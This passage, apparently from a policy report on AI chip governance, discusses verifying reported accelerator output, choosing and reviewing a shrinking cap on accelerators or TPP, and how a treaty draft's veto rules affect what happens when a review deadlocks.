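Even if the legal limit is in TPP, inspectors can use wafer counts to check reported chip output. A factory that finished 10,000 wafers but reported only 100,000 two-die accelerators would have to explain where the rest of the silicon went, since ordinary yields would produce at least twice as many. Article VI of the treaty draft would give inspectors access to every production stage they need for this check.

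### Choosing a shrink rate and reviewing it

If the cap shrank each year at a rate based on past growth, it would probably shrink too slowly at first, because a cap on the number of accelerators gives companies a reason to put more dies into each package. If packages went from two dies to ten in five years and each die improved 15% a year, computing power per accelerator would grow about 59% a year. Total permitted computing power would then roughly double over the five years, even if the cap shrank 27% a year.

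If growth slowed to 8% instead, the same shrink rate would cut computing power by 70%. A government that already wanted to reduce AI computing power might accept that, but one that had promised industry a stable limit could not. Regulators could correct the chip limit whenever permitted TPP moved more than, say, 20% from the target. But they would need to know each chip model's TPP to do this, and could then set the limit in TPP instead.

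Reviews can correct such mistakes, but they also give companies a regular opportunity to lobby. US export rules have already met industry opposition. According to Morrison Foerster, the government abandoned the AI Diffusion Framework amid protests from industry and partner countries. Fudan University reports that the March 2026 draft alarmed the industry and caused chipmakers' shares to fall before it was withdrawn. CNAS expects chipmakers to use the H200 decision to push for exports of more advanced chips.

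Governments have also used reviews to close gaps. The United States revised its chip thresholds in 2023, a year after introducing them, and Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, reported that further updates were expected at least once a year. Governments can also act quickly. The Commerce Department issued the November 2026 rule as an "interim final" rule, which let it skip the usual notice and comment period (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

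Changing a limit would be harder under an international agreement. In the treaty draft, the head of the technical body can change the size limit for unmonitored clusters immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council's initial members are the United States and China, and either can veto the change.

The default when a review fails therefore matters as much as the review itself. If the limit is a fixed number of accelerators, permitted computing power keeps growing during a deadlock, so any member that wants a looser cap can get one by blocking the review. If the limit is set in TPP, a deadlock leaves permitted computing power unchanged. If the limit is a number that shrinks automatically, it keeps shrinking during a deadlock, and companies that want a higher limit have to persuade every member.
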